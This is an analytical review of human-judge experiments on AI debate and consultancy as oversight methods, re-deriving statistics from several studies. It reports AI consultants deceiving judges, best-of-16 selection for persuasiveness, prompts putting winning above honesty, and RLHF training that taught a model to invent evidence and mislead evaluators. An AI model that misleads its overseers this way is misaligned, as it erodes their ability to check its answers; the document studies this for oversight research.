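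This weakness helps explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the adviser. An opponent helps the judge by finding evidence that the other side left out, which GPT-4 rarely did. Incorrect GPT-4 consultants also fooled few judges, so an opponent had little deception to correct.

The difference between human and GPT-4 deception rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01, assuming about 48 human and 38 GPT-4 sessions with incorrect consultants). It is less certain that judges really did better when the GPT-4 consultant was incorrect (87%) than when it was correct (74%). With about 38 sessions of each kind, a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if judges were equally good at both. The team offers an explanation for this gap, but the gap may be noise.

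Judges also differed greatly in how well they handled GPT-4 consultants. The team fitted a statistical model of how much skill varies between judges in each condition. Its estimates imply that in GPT-4 consultancy, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right only about half the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% of the time. These estimates are rough because each judge had only a handful of these sessions, but the 13% deception rate is probably an average over some judges who knew how to expose GPT-4 and others who didn't.

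### Confidence

Judges were best calibrated in human debate, where the ECE of their final verdicts was 0.11, compared with 0.16 or 0.17 in the other conditions. If verdicts fell evenly across the bins, even perfectly calibrated judges would show an ECE of about 0.06 in 154 verdicts and 0.07 in 96 by chance. All four figures are well above what chance alone would usually produce. The difference of 0.06 between human debate and human consultancy is less certain, because it is no larger than the error that chance typically adds to either figure.

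The calibration curves include the probabilities judges gave after every turn. Judges who reported more than 90% confidence were overconfident in all four conditions. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied, and overconfident in human consultancy.

By this turn-by-turn measure, GPT-4 debate had the lowest ECE. Michael and colleagues attribute this to judges often staying between 50% and 60%, where they were better calibrated than at other confidence levels. Judges who have learned nothing and report 50% are perfectly calibrated, so the low ECE does not show that GPT-4's debates helped the judges.

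High confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even in human debate. When judges reported at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% across all human debates, so an overseer who accepted only those verdicts would have lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. Disputable answer keys may explain much of the gap between confidence and accuracy, although judges who knew about them could have lowered their confidence.

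The published results don't include ROC area, which would directly measure how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones in each condition. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) placed the experiment's data in the university's public archive as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so others should be able to calculate the ROC area.

Miscalibration lowered judges' scores in human consultancy. They averaged −1.24 bits (the unit of a base-2 logarithmic score), whereas equally accurate judges who always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83. The penalty for extra rounds accounted for around 0.15 to 0.2 of the difference. Without that penalty, the judges averaged roughly −1.05, slightly worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% every time without reading anything from the consultant.

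A few confident mistakes are enough to cancel the benefit of being right three-quarters of the time. A judge who gives the correct answer a 1% chance scores −6.6 bits. Five such verdicts among 96 sessions would alone lower the average by about a third of a bit. An overseer could have scored better than the judges by ignoring their stated probabilities and assigning 74% to every verdict, but would have needed to know the judges' accuracy beforehand.

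Judges clearly beat the 50% strategy only in human debate, where they averaged roughly −0.8 without the penalty. Both GPT-4 conditions averaged near −1. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from accuracy. Without the penalties, the two formats differ by about 0.28 bits, and the difference in accuracy alone would account for about 0.2 bits if judges were calibrated. The small remainder, which also favours debate, reflects how judges used their confidence.

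### How well the comparison holds up

The difference between 84% and 74% is of borderline statistical significance. Judges could have been right in either 129 or 130 of the 154 debates, since both round to 84%. An ordinary two-sided test gives p = 0.06 for 129 and p = 0.04 for 130. The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, so debate probably helped these judges, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

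The team introduced the four conditions in stages, collecting debates from February 2023, developing consultancy in June and adding GPT-4 in July. By June, the participants had months of practice at judging debates, while consultancy was new to them. Most were also competitive debaters, used to weighing two opposing cases. Some of debate's lead may come from that experience. But the timing could also have favored consultancy, because the consultants were new to their role too, and with more practice those arguing for wrong answers might have deceived more judges.

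The same people, stories and questions also appear repeatedly in the data, which violates the simple test's assumption that sessions are independent. The 154 debates cover only about 54 stories. Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story were more alike than verdicts in general. They found little sign of this, but with fewer than three debates per story, they could have missed a moderate effect. Because the set of judges changed over the months, they also ran a second test that allows for differences in skill between judges. In that test, an average judge's estimated accuracy is about 86% in human debate and 75% in human consultancy, and the difference is again only just significant (p = 0.0487).

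Disputable questions are a smaller problem for this comparison because the team drew all its questions from the same filtered set, so they lower accuracy in every condition. They matter more for judging debate's absolute accuracy. Debate judges fell 8.5 percentage points short of the team's estimated realistic maximum of 92.5%. Michael and colleagues note that the maximum may be higher, since debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question's writer had intended even when they disagreed with it. If so, more of the judges' errors were avoidable.

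A stronger claim in the paper is that more skilled advisers make debate work better and consultancy work worse. If that holds for AI systems, debate becomes more valuable as models improve. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and a rough test of whether the two changes differ from each other gives a p-value of about 0.13. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill; for example, GPT-4 was trained to be honest. The claim has better support for consultancy than for debate, because people deceived three times as many judges as GPT-4 did.

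It is also unclear which feature of debate helped. Unlike a consultancy judge, a debate judge sees a case for each answer and sees the debaters attack each other's cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later added a "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI advisers, this was the earlier paper's strongest baseline. Some of debate's ten-point advantage in the New York experiment may likewise come from having two advisers, whether or not they argue with each other.

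Michael and colleagues also worry that their debaters may have missed some ways to defend a false answer, or given up on them too soon. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy in debate partly reflects the limits of the people who argued for wrong answers, and a system trained extensively to win debates might find those strategies. The team couldn't settle this by rereading the transcripts, because they would have had to invent better deceptive arguments and guess how the judge and the other debater would have responded.

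The judges also had no stake in the answers and almost no opinion about them beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would help someone who already believes the wrong answer, for instance on a political question. In a talk the following year, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still saw the results as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but stressed that they came from only one domain.

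### The argument over whether the results are promising

The paper calls debate "a promising approach". When it appeared in November 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, called 84% accuracy against 74% a mediocre result. The commenter suspected that academic incentives would have led the team to call almost any outcome promising, and thought readers should treat this one as negative in practice. Only one pair of conditions differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04), and the commenter had not checked whether the team had corrected for multiple comparisons. The commenter was still glad that somebody had run the experiment, and accepted that some other findings, such as GPT-4's poor ratings as a debater, were statistically strong.

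Michael replied that he and his colleagues sincerely considered the result positive. He said they had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, but human debate versus human consultancy was the comparison they had cared about from the start. That is believable, because they created consultancy as a baseline for debate. If it was the main comparison, no adjustment is necessary, though the p-value remains weak evidence. Another commenter answered the charge of spin by noting that some of the same researchers had already reported, in the titles of two published studies, that debate did *not* help.

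Michael also gave reasons to expect a small effect. The stories take about half an hour to read, so the advisers know only a little more than the judge, and he expects debate to help more when the knowledge gap is larger. Consultancy is also a fairly strong baseline, because a persistent judge can keep questioning the consultant until satisfied. Gathering more data was labor-intensive, since each human debate took around two person-hours in total.

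In the reply most relevant to the 84% figure, another of the paper's authors wrote that he and Michael had judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. He guessed that more careful judges could raise accuracy in debate to 90% or higher. Both authors thought that many errors in debate were careless and could be prevented by training, whereas judges in consultancy had often erred because the consultant hid the evidence.

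A perfect record in 36 debates is unlikely to be luck alone. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would manage it about once in 500 attempts. But these two judges were picked as the best after the results were known, and they had helped design the experiment. The other judges were right about 80% of the time. In the team's statistical model, judges differ less in skill, and one who is a standard deviation above average is right in about 90% of human debates. That fits the guess about what careful judges could achieve, but the experiment didn't test whether training would bring the others up to that level.

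## Language-model consultants selected for persuasiveness: the experiment of 2024

The GPT-4 consultants in New York deceived judges in only 13% of their sessions, probably because they argued badly for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues gave human judges a more persuasive consultant. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they had GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable model available to them, write many versions of each argument, and they kept the one most likely to win.

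### Choosing the most persuasive draft

For each argument, the adviser wrote 16 drafts. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, read each draft as a judge would and gave a probability for each of the two answers. The program added to the transcript the draft that led to the highest probability for the adviser's answer. In a debate, the opponent's argument for that round had not been written yet, so the program substituted a stock sentence in which the opponent merely claimed to be right.

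This procedure is called best-of-N sampling, with N = 16 here. It needs no answer key, because it selects for persuasiveness rather than truth. Members of the team regard it as a rough substitute for a moderate amount of training on judges' approval. When the judges were language models, the selection helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones.

Consultants assigned correct and incorrect answers received the same instructions. Before writing, each consultant restated its position in a private scratchpad and reminded itself not to concede. The instructions also said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The team avoided telling a model that its assigned answer was wrong, because models that knew this were more likely to admit it to the judge. Such admissions make judges look accurate without showing that they can detect a wrong answer.

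### The judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. They paid everyone $35 an hour during training, selection and the experiment. Judges earned no bonus for accuracy and had no leaderboard like the one in New York.

In the first week, each recruit judged 24 training questions, six in each format (static and interactive consultancy, static and interactive debate). The questions came from an easier set about articles in the online magazine *Slate*, and recruits saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and didn't learn the answers. The team then dropped nine people whose verdicts agreed least with the group's or whose written explanations were poor.

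The team selected judges by agreement rather than accuracy, because an overseer who needs debate or consultancy has no answer key. When the researchers later ranked the recruits by accuracy, the order was almost the same, so the 21 remaining judges were more accurate than the original 30.

Over the next five weeks, these judges gave 2,362 verdicts in seven smaller experiments while the team adjusted its prompts and rules. The main test began on 20 December 2023. It used 47 questions, each about a different story, and produced 953 verdicts, roughly 240 in each format. The program generated a new transcript for every verdict, so judges who answered the same question in the same format read different arguments.

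### Accuracy

Judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions. The gap of ten percentage points between debate and consultancy is the same as the gap between human debate and human consultancy in New York, but it is less likely to be due to chance. With about 475 verdicts in each format, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15 points if the verdicts are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the verdicts come from only 21 judges and 47 questions and so aren't fully independent.

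The smaller experiments support the result. Debate beat consultancy in every one that included both, and accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo experiments. In one of them, the team for the first time gave consultants twice as many words per argument as debaters, to test whether debate had been winning only because its transcripts were longer, and debate still won.

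The first of these experiments, in November 2023, used the older GPT-4 and kept the first draft of each argument. In New York, judges had done no better with GPT-4 debates than with GPT-4 consultancies, with accuracies of 78% and 80% respectively. In the new experiment they did better with debate, and were right at least 86% of the time in static debate. The weak result in New York was therefore not due to the model alone. Different prompts, longer arguments or the choice of judges may explain the change.

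Judges were equally accurate in interactive debate, where they could question the debaters, and in static debate, where they could not. This surprised the team, because an interactive judge can ask about whatever is still unclear. But judges could ask questions only twice, after the first and second rounds, and an opponent may already raise many of the objections that a judge would have raised.

Judges in consultancy may have been slightly more accurate when they questioned the consultant themselves. Khan and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was significant in both the static format (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). If they used an ordinary two-sided test, these p-values correspond to leads of about 12 and 7 points. Judges who questioned the consultant themselves would then have been about five points more accurate than those who read GPT-4-Turbo's questions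 and the replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How often the incorrect consultants won

Khan and colleagues show the judges' accuracy with incorrect consultants in a chart but do not give the numbers. Their analysis of all 161 wrong verdicts allows an estimate. For each one, they read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and noted one or more causes.

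Judges chose the wrong answer in 22 of every 100 consultancies. In 74% of these errors, one cause was that the judge failed to get key evidence out of an incorrect consultant, so at least 16 of the 22 involved an incorrect consultant. In 13%, one cause was that a correct consultant chose poor quotes, so at least 3 involved a correct consultant and at most 19 an incorrect one. The team reports that consultants were split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Assuming 50 incorrect consultants per 100 sessions, the deception rate (the share of incorrect consultants whose judge chose the wrong answer) was between 33% and 38%.

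Sampling error adds about six points in either direction, since there were around 240 sessions with an incorrect consultant. The same reasoning puts judges' accuracy with correct consultants between 89% and 94%. Bayes' rule again gives the reliability of a verdict when consultants are evenly split:

| | Human consultants, 2023 | GPT-4 consultants, 2023 | GPT-4-Turbo consultants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
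| Judge agrees with a correct consultant | 88% | 74% | 89–94% |
| Judge agrees with an incorrect consultant | 40% | 13% | 33–38% |
| Verdict is right when the judge agrees | 69% | 85% | 71–73% |
| Verdict is right when the judge disagrees | 83% | 77% | 86–92% |

Judges responded to GPT-4-Turbo much as the New York judges had responded to people. They accepted most of the answers it argued for, and more than a quarter of the answers they accepted were wrong. GPT-4's low deception rate in 2023 was therefore a poor guide to what language models could do a few months later.

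The selection of drafts may not fully explain the result, because other conditions changed too. The New York judges had shared tricks for exposing GPT-4 and could keep asking questions for as long as they liked. In 2024, half the consultancies were static, and in the other half judges could speak only twice. The 2024 team had also spent weeks removing wording that led advisers arguing for wrong answers to concede.

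People without an adviser were wrong 40% of the time, so judges facing an incorrect consultant seem to have done no worse than people who heard no arguments. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that incorrect consultants did harm mainly by keeping judges from learning the answer, and misled few people beyond those already misled by the wording of the answers. Correct consultants cut the error rate from 40% to about 10%. An overseer who doesn't know whether a judge's consultant was correct still faces a serious problem, because the judge will often be just as willing to believe an incorrect one.

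### Weaker advisers

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues repeated the test on 32 new questions with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and collected 519 verdicts. Whether the consultant was correct affected judges' accuracy less than it had with GPT-4-Turbo. The team takes this as a sign that these consultants were less persuasive. Accuracy in debate was also lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo.

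This fits the idea from New York that more skilled advisers make debate more useful and consultancy more dangerous, but the comparison covers only a few models, on different sets of questions. The two weaker models also produced very similar results with human judges, although model judges had rated Claude 2.1 far above GPT-3.5 as a debater. Different things apparently persuade people and language models, so a model that selects drafts by simulating a judge may miss some of what would persuade a person.

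The deception rate of 33% to 38% may also be lower than the same underlying model could have achieved with different training. Companies had trained all the advisers to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues expect that models trained only to be helpful would argue better for wrong answers. They had no access to such models. They tried a version of GPT-4 without the helpfulness and honesty training, but it was too poor at following instructions.

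### Differences between judges

The judges' accuracy varied most with incorrect consultants, where some judges did very well and others very badly. Their accuracy with correct consultants varied about as little as it did in debate. Khan and colleagues conclude that debate gives more consistent results from one judge to another.

Some of this spread is due to small samples. Each judge had about 23 debates but only about 11 sessions with an incorrect consultant. If all 21 judges were equally skilled and had a 65% chance of being right against an incorrect consultant, their accuracies over 11 sessions would still have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In debate, with an 88% chance of being right over 23 sessions, the standard deviation would be about 7 points. Chance alone would therefore make judges' accuracies vary about twice as much with incorrect consultants as in debate.

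Even so, judges probably do differ in skill. The New York team's statistical model also suggested that some judges were much better than others at exposing GPT-4 consultants. An overseer using consultancy would need to know which judges have this skill, but 11 sessions per judge are too few to identify them reliably.

After the fourth of the smaller experiments, the team surveyed the 21 judges, and 16 replied. Of those, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Relying on quotes is sensible when the software confirms their wording, but a consultant can still mislead judges by quoting accurately and leaving out the lines that matter.

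### What the judges' confidence was worth

Judges stated their confidence in the chosen answer in steps of five points, from 55% to 95%.

Confidence was most useful in debate. In static debate, Khan and colleagues set aside every verdict with less than 75% confidence and kept 65% of the verdicts, of which 94% were right. Since 88% of all the verdicts were right, those that the team set aside must have been right about 77% of the time:

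(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 0.77.

In 100 static debates, judges would make about 12 errors, and about 8 of those would be among the 35 verdicts below the threshold. An overseer could catch two-thirds of the errors by having someone read the stories behind those 35 verdicts, which is about a third of the work of checking all 100. Discarding the 35 would waste about 27 correct verdicts.

These figures also give a rough idea of how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. About 69% of right verdicts reached the 75% threshold, compared with 33% of wrong ones. This threshold alone gives an ROC area of just under 0.7, where 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative. The full range of stated probabilities would probably give a somewhat higher figure.

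Consultancy judges had lower selective accuracy than debate judges at every threshold and worse Brier scores, partly because they were less accurate overall. Average confidence shows more clearly whether they knew how often they were wrong. Consultancy judges made nearly twice as many mistakes as debate judges but were only slightly less confident, so they hardly noticed how much less reliable their verdicts were.

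If a judge asks the consultant for evidence against its answer and gets none, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. In debate, the opponent has a reason to present any that exists.

### Why these judges were underconfident

Debate judges in 2024 were right more often than their confidence implied. Judges of human debates in New York had also been underconfident when their confidence was below 90%, but they were overconfident above that level.

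The 95% limit explains only a small part of the difference in calibration between the New York and 2024 judges. New York judges who reported at least 95% confidence in a human debate were right 88% of the time, so they would still have been overconfident by seven points if the website had capped their confidence at 95%. The limit also can't explain why 2024 judges who reported 55% to 70% confidence were right about 77% of the time, since they could have reported higher confidence.

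Better answer keys may matter more. Doubtful keys had limited the New York judges to an estimated 92.5% accuracy at best. In 2024, the researchers checked every question and pair of answers by hand. Pooled verdicts from several judges then matched the key on as many as 98% of the questions, so very few keys were likely to be wrong. With equally reliable keys, much of the New York judges' overconfidence at the highest confidence levels might have disappeared.

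The selection of judges probably contributed too, because removing the least accurate recruits raises the group's accuracy without necessarily raising its confidence. But the New York judges were mostly experienced debaters, and accuracy in debate was only four points higher in 2024, so selection seems unlikely to account for most of the difference.

Feedback could have raised or lowered judges' confidence. The New York judges learned the right answer after every session, which should have helped them correct their overconfidence, yet they were still overconfident when they felt most certain. The 2024 judges learned no answers after training, so they couldn't know that they were right in 88% of debates and had little reason to become more confident.

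The judges' training may also have made them cautious. At first, the website showed recruits a score based on a proper scoring rule, but many of them wrongly concluded that they should always report the highest confidence. The team removed the score, told the judges to aim for accurate probabilities and paid them to spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. Judges who have just learned that extreme answers are a mistake may avoid them even when the evidence is strong.

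The fixed number of rounds probably mattered as well. New York judges could end a session as soon as one side seemed convincing, and they often stopped too early. Stopping then tends to produce a high final probability, even if another round would have lowered it. In 2024, every session ran for three rounds, so judges saw a reply to the argument that had impressed them. They also had to give a verdict even when they still had questions, and 44% of survey respondents wanted more than three rounds.

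The most plausible reasons for the overconfidence in New York are doubtful answer keys and early stopping, and for the underconfidence in 2024, the lack of feedback and the calibration training. Neither team varied these conditions separately. An overseer therefore can't assume that judges' stated probabilities will be too low or too high in a new setting, and would need to test the judges on questions with known answers.

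### Pooling verdicts

Each question had between four and eight verdicts in each format, so Khan and colleagues also tried combining them. They compared a simple majority, the verdict of the most confident judge, and majorities in which confident judges counted for more. Every method raised accuracy in every format, by up to ten percentage points. Weighting by confidence worked best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, or as few as one mistake on 47 questions.

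If five judges are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 98.6% of the time. The best pooled results come close to this, so most mistakes in debate cannot have come from questions that everyone got wrong. Either individual judges made errors, or a particular transcript contained weak arguments for the right answer. The team could not tell which, because every judge read a different transcript. Extra judges are enough to correct individual errors, but correcting for weak transcripts also requires new debates.

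In consultancy, pooling also combines the judgments of people who heard different sides. The program assigned the consultant's side separately for each judge, so six judges considering the same question would nearly always include some with a correct consultant and some with an incorrect one. Part of the gain from pooling consultancies therefore comes from the group having heard both sides, as each judge in a debate does. That part would disappear if all the consultants defended the same wrong answer, as copies of a single misleading model might.

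### How far the claim reaches

The paper's title states as a general rule that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. In an online discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the work but thought the abstract overstated the results. He wanted the abstract to specify that debate had helped on QuALITY, with debaters who knew more than the judges but were otherwise similar to them. He considered questions about a hidden passage a narrow domain that might differ in important ways from future uses of debate, and he asked the team to say more about failures on other tasks.

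Dan Valentine, who ran the experiments with human judges, agreed that the domain was narrow and that debate needed testing elsewhere. He said the team had tried to keep the abstract short, and promised to add caveats. He also noted that an appendix described the failed attempts on other tasks. Greenblatt did not see those failures as strong evidence against debate. He suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough for debate to work without a hidden passage.

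The preprint's abstract now includes the promised caveat, specifying "the QuALITY comprehension task" and describing the judges as otherwise equally capable. The abstract that Khan and colleagues published in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference in July 2024 contains neither qualification and says that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions.

Another participant in the discussion objected to the title and suggested changing "leads" to "led", so that it described only one set of experiments. He worried that people working on AI policy might read only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth in general. Greenblatt found the title acceptable by the field's usual standards and thought abstracts mattered more. But the consultancy results give the worry some support, because persuasive consultants who were assigned the wrong answer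 and had no opponent convinced the judge about a third of the time.

### More persuasive models since 2024

Later studies found that newer models are more persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo's performance alone would suggest, though these studies did not hide a passage from the people being persuaded. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a design similar to consultancy. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The quiz takers earned money for right answers and knew the advice might not be helpful.

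Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35% when a human did. They chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 85% when a human did. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its lead was 11 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer and only 4 when it argued for the right one. If half the arguments were for the right answer, a quiz taker who accepted the answer Claude argued for would be right about 66% of the time, and one who accepted the answer a human argued for would be right about 71% of the time.

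Those deception rates aren't directly comparable with those from hidden-passage experiments. The quiz included trivia and forecasting questions, so people could use what they already knew to resist a wrong answer, but they had no verified quotes to help them check what a persuader said. The study by Liu and colleagues does show that a model from late 2024 could mislead people more often than paid human persuaders could, on questions with a definite answer.

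The largest recent comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in opinion. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text and rated their agreement again. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. A further eight hours of coaching with the AI did not close the gap.

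The models seem to have been more persuasive mostly because they wrote more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the coached debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to short messages at human speed, the models were no more persuasive than the debaters. These limits also reduced factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

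People were poor at noticing which of these claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This is the finding most relevant to consultancy, because a judge who can't recognise a false claim has to rely on evidence someone else has checked.

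Persuasion also affected how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children in the last experiment. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations, and most of the change in opinions had disappeared after five to ten months. However, a judge gives a verdict immediately after the arguments, when persuasion is at its strongest.

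None of this shows how often a current model would deceive a judge about a hidden story. The 2024 word limits would not restrict it much, since consultants could already write up to 300 words at a time. Verified quotes would be a bigger obstacle, because making many claims is less persuasive when judges trust only those backed by a genuine quotation. But a newer model might also be better at finding genuine lines that support a wrong answer, and at answering a judge's questions without revealing what it has left out. In debate, the same abilities would help the opposing adviser expose the omission.

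Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment with human judges and current models. The estimate that about a third of incorrect consultants succeed still comes from an experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, and the persuasion studies suggest that the rate today is more likely to be higher than lower.

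## Reading-comprehension experiments in which judges could see the text briefly

Before the New York University experiment, some of the same researchers ran two studies in which judges could look at the story briefly. In both, judges who read an argument for each answer were no more accurate than judges who didn't. The questions came from the same dataset as those in the later experiment, so the difference in results might show the effect of hiding the passage, although the early studies also differed in other ways, including what they compared debate with.

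### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read stories and defend assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotes from the story. Every question had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, written independently. For each judge who chose their answer, writers earned 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

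The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the whole story. Clicking a quote took them to its place in the text. In the invented case of Marek's beacon, a judge could have clicked the quote about his steady hand and read the sentence before it, in which he counts the sick.

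Some judges saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotes, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, according to how they had picked the wrong answer:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62–70% |
| Story and quotes | 72–74% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 68–72% |

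In every group, the quotes helped, and adding the arguments lowered accuracy by two to five points. The team concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

The time limit doesn't seem to explain this. Judges who saw the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, well under the limit, and slower judges were no more accurate. In a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same results.

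Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate. Judges who said they read the quotes did better than those who didn't.

### Five minutes and a round of replies

Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs rebuttal, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) they had ten new writers counter the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. These judges gave a verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each and the story available throughout. For comparison, the judges also answered questions with the quotes but no arguments.

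Judges could also abstain. They answered on a seven-point slider with abstention in the middle and three levels of confidence on each side. At first, the bonuses made abstaining the best choice for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The team later raised this threshold to 75%. These are the results after the replies:

| Abstain unless | Judge saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when the judge answered |
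|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% sure | Quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% sure | Quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Judges did slightly worse with arguments than without under the 60% rule. Under the 75% rule, their accuracy on the questions they answered was the same with or without arguments. The replies changed little either way. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the reported test seems to include only 13 judges, so the study could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

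The arguments were reasonably good. When members of the team reread a sample against the stories, they rated each type of argument above 7 out of 10 on average and judged that 85% to 90% of the replies addressed the opposing argument. They also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to debate, so a good argument for the "wrong" answer may have been reasonable.

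### What a confident answer meant

Under the 60% rule, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong than judges who saw only quotes, and less often confidently right. Under the 75% rule, judges who read arguments were slightly less often confidently wrong. Only the change of rule had a statistically significant effect on confidence, so the apparent effect of the arguments could be noise.

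The bonuses also affect what "confident" means here. Under the 60% rule, the highest confidence level earned 60 cents for a right answer and cost 60 cents for a wrong one. The middle level earned 45 cents or cost 30. If *p* is the judge's probability of being right, the highest level pays better on average when

0.60*p* − 0.60(1 − *p*) > 0.45*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 67%. A judge who was 70% sure should therefore have moved the slider all the way, and would have been "confidently wrong" 30% of the time even with perfect calibration. Under the 75% rule, the highest level earned 45 cents or cost 55, the middle level earned 40 or cost 33, and the threshold for the highest level rises to about 81%. A judge who was 75% sure would have chosen the highest confidence under the first rule and the lowest under the second, with no change in belief.

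Fewer confident errors under the stricter rule don't show that judges had become better at recognising their mistakes. The abstentions are more informative. When judges had read arguments, the stricter rule reduced right final verdicts by 7.5 percentage points and wrong ones by 7.4. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, the verdicts judges now withheld would have been right about half the time, no better than guessing, compared with about two-thirds of the time without arguments. Judges apparently had some idea of which answers were guesses, but gave many of them anyway under the first rule.

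Judges also had reasons other than money for not abstaining. In a survey after the pilot, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses, they also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often. The judges had more practice by then too, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the bonuses, the message or the practice. An overseer who wants judges to admit doubt should probably provide all three.

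### An adviser trained on human approval

In the two debate studies, writers argued for the answers they were given. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a single model that chose its own answer and was not told to deceive. They compared people's verdicts on arguments the model wrote before and after it was trained to win human approval.

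The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the question, two answers, the story and the model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes and on average used all of it. They couldn't question the model and saw no argument for the other answer.

The team trained the model (based on Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) in two ways. One used a program that imitated the judges of Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage experiment. The other used a program that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. These are the evaluators' results on QuALITY questions:

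| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts in error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated hidden-passage judges | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Imitated chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The acceptance rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it missed. The model's accuracy hardly improved. About three-quarters of the evaluators made more errors after the training, which suggests that the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, although Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer, which inflates the error rate for correct answers.

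After training, the model was better at inventing evidence, choosing genuine lines that seemed to support a wrong answer, and keeping its argument consistent. Judges could see the story, but three minutes often wasn't enough to check the argument against it. In the hidden-passage experiments, software verified the quotes, and consultants arguing for a wrong answer persuaded judges about 33% to 40% of the time, except for the clumsy GPT-4 consultants of 2023. Brief access to the text may protect a judge less than verified quotes do, though the experiments used different questions, judges and advisers.

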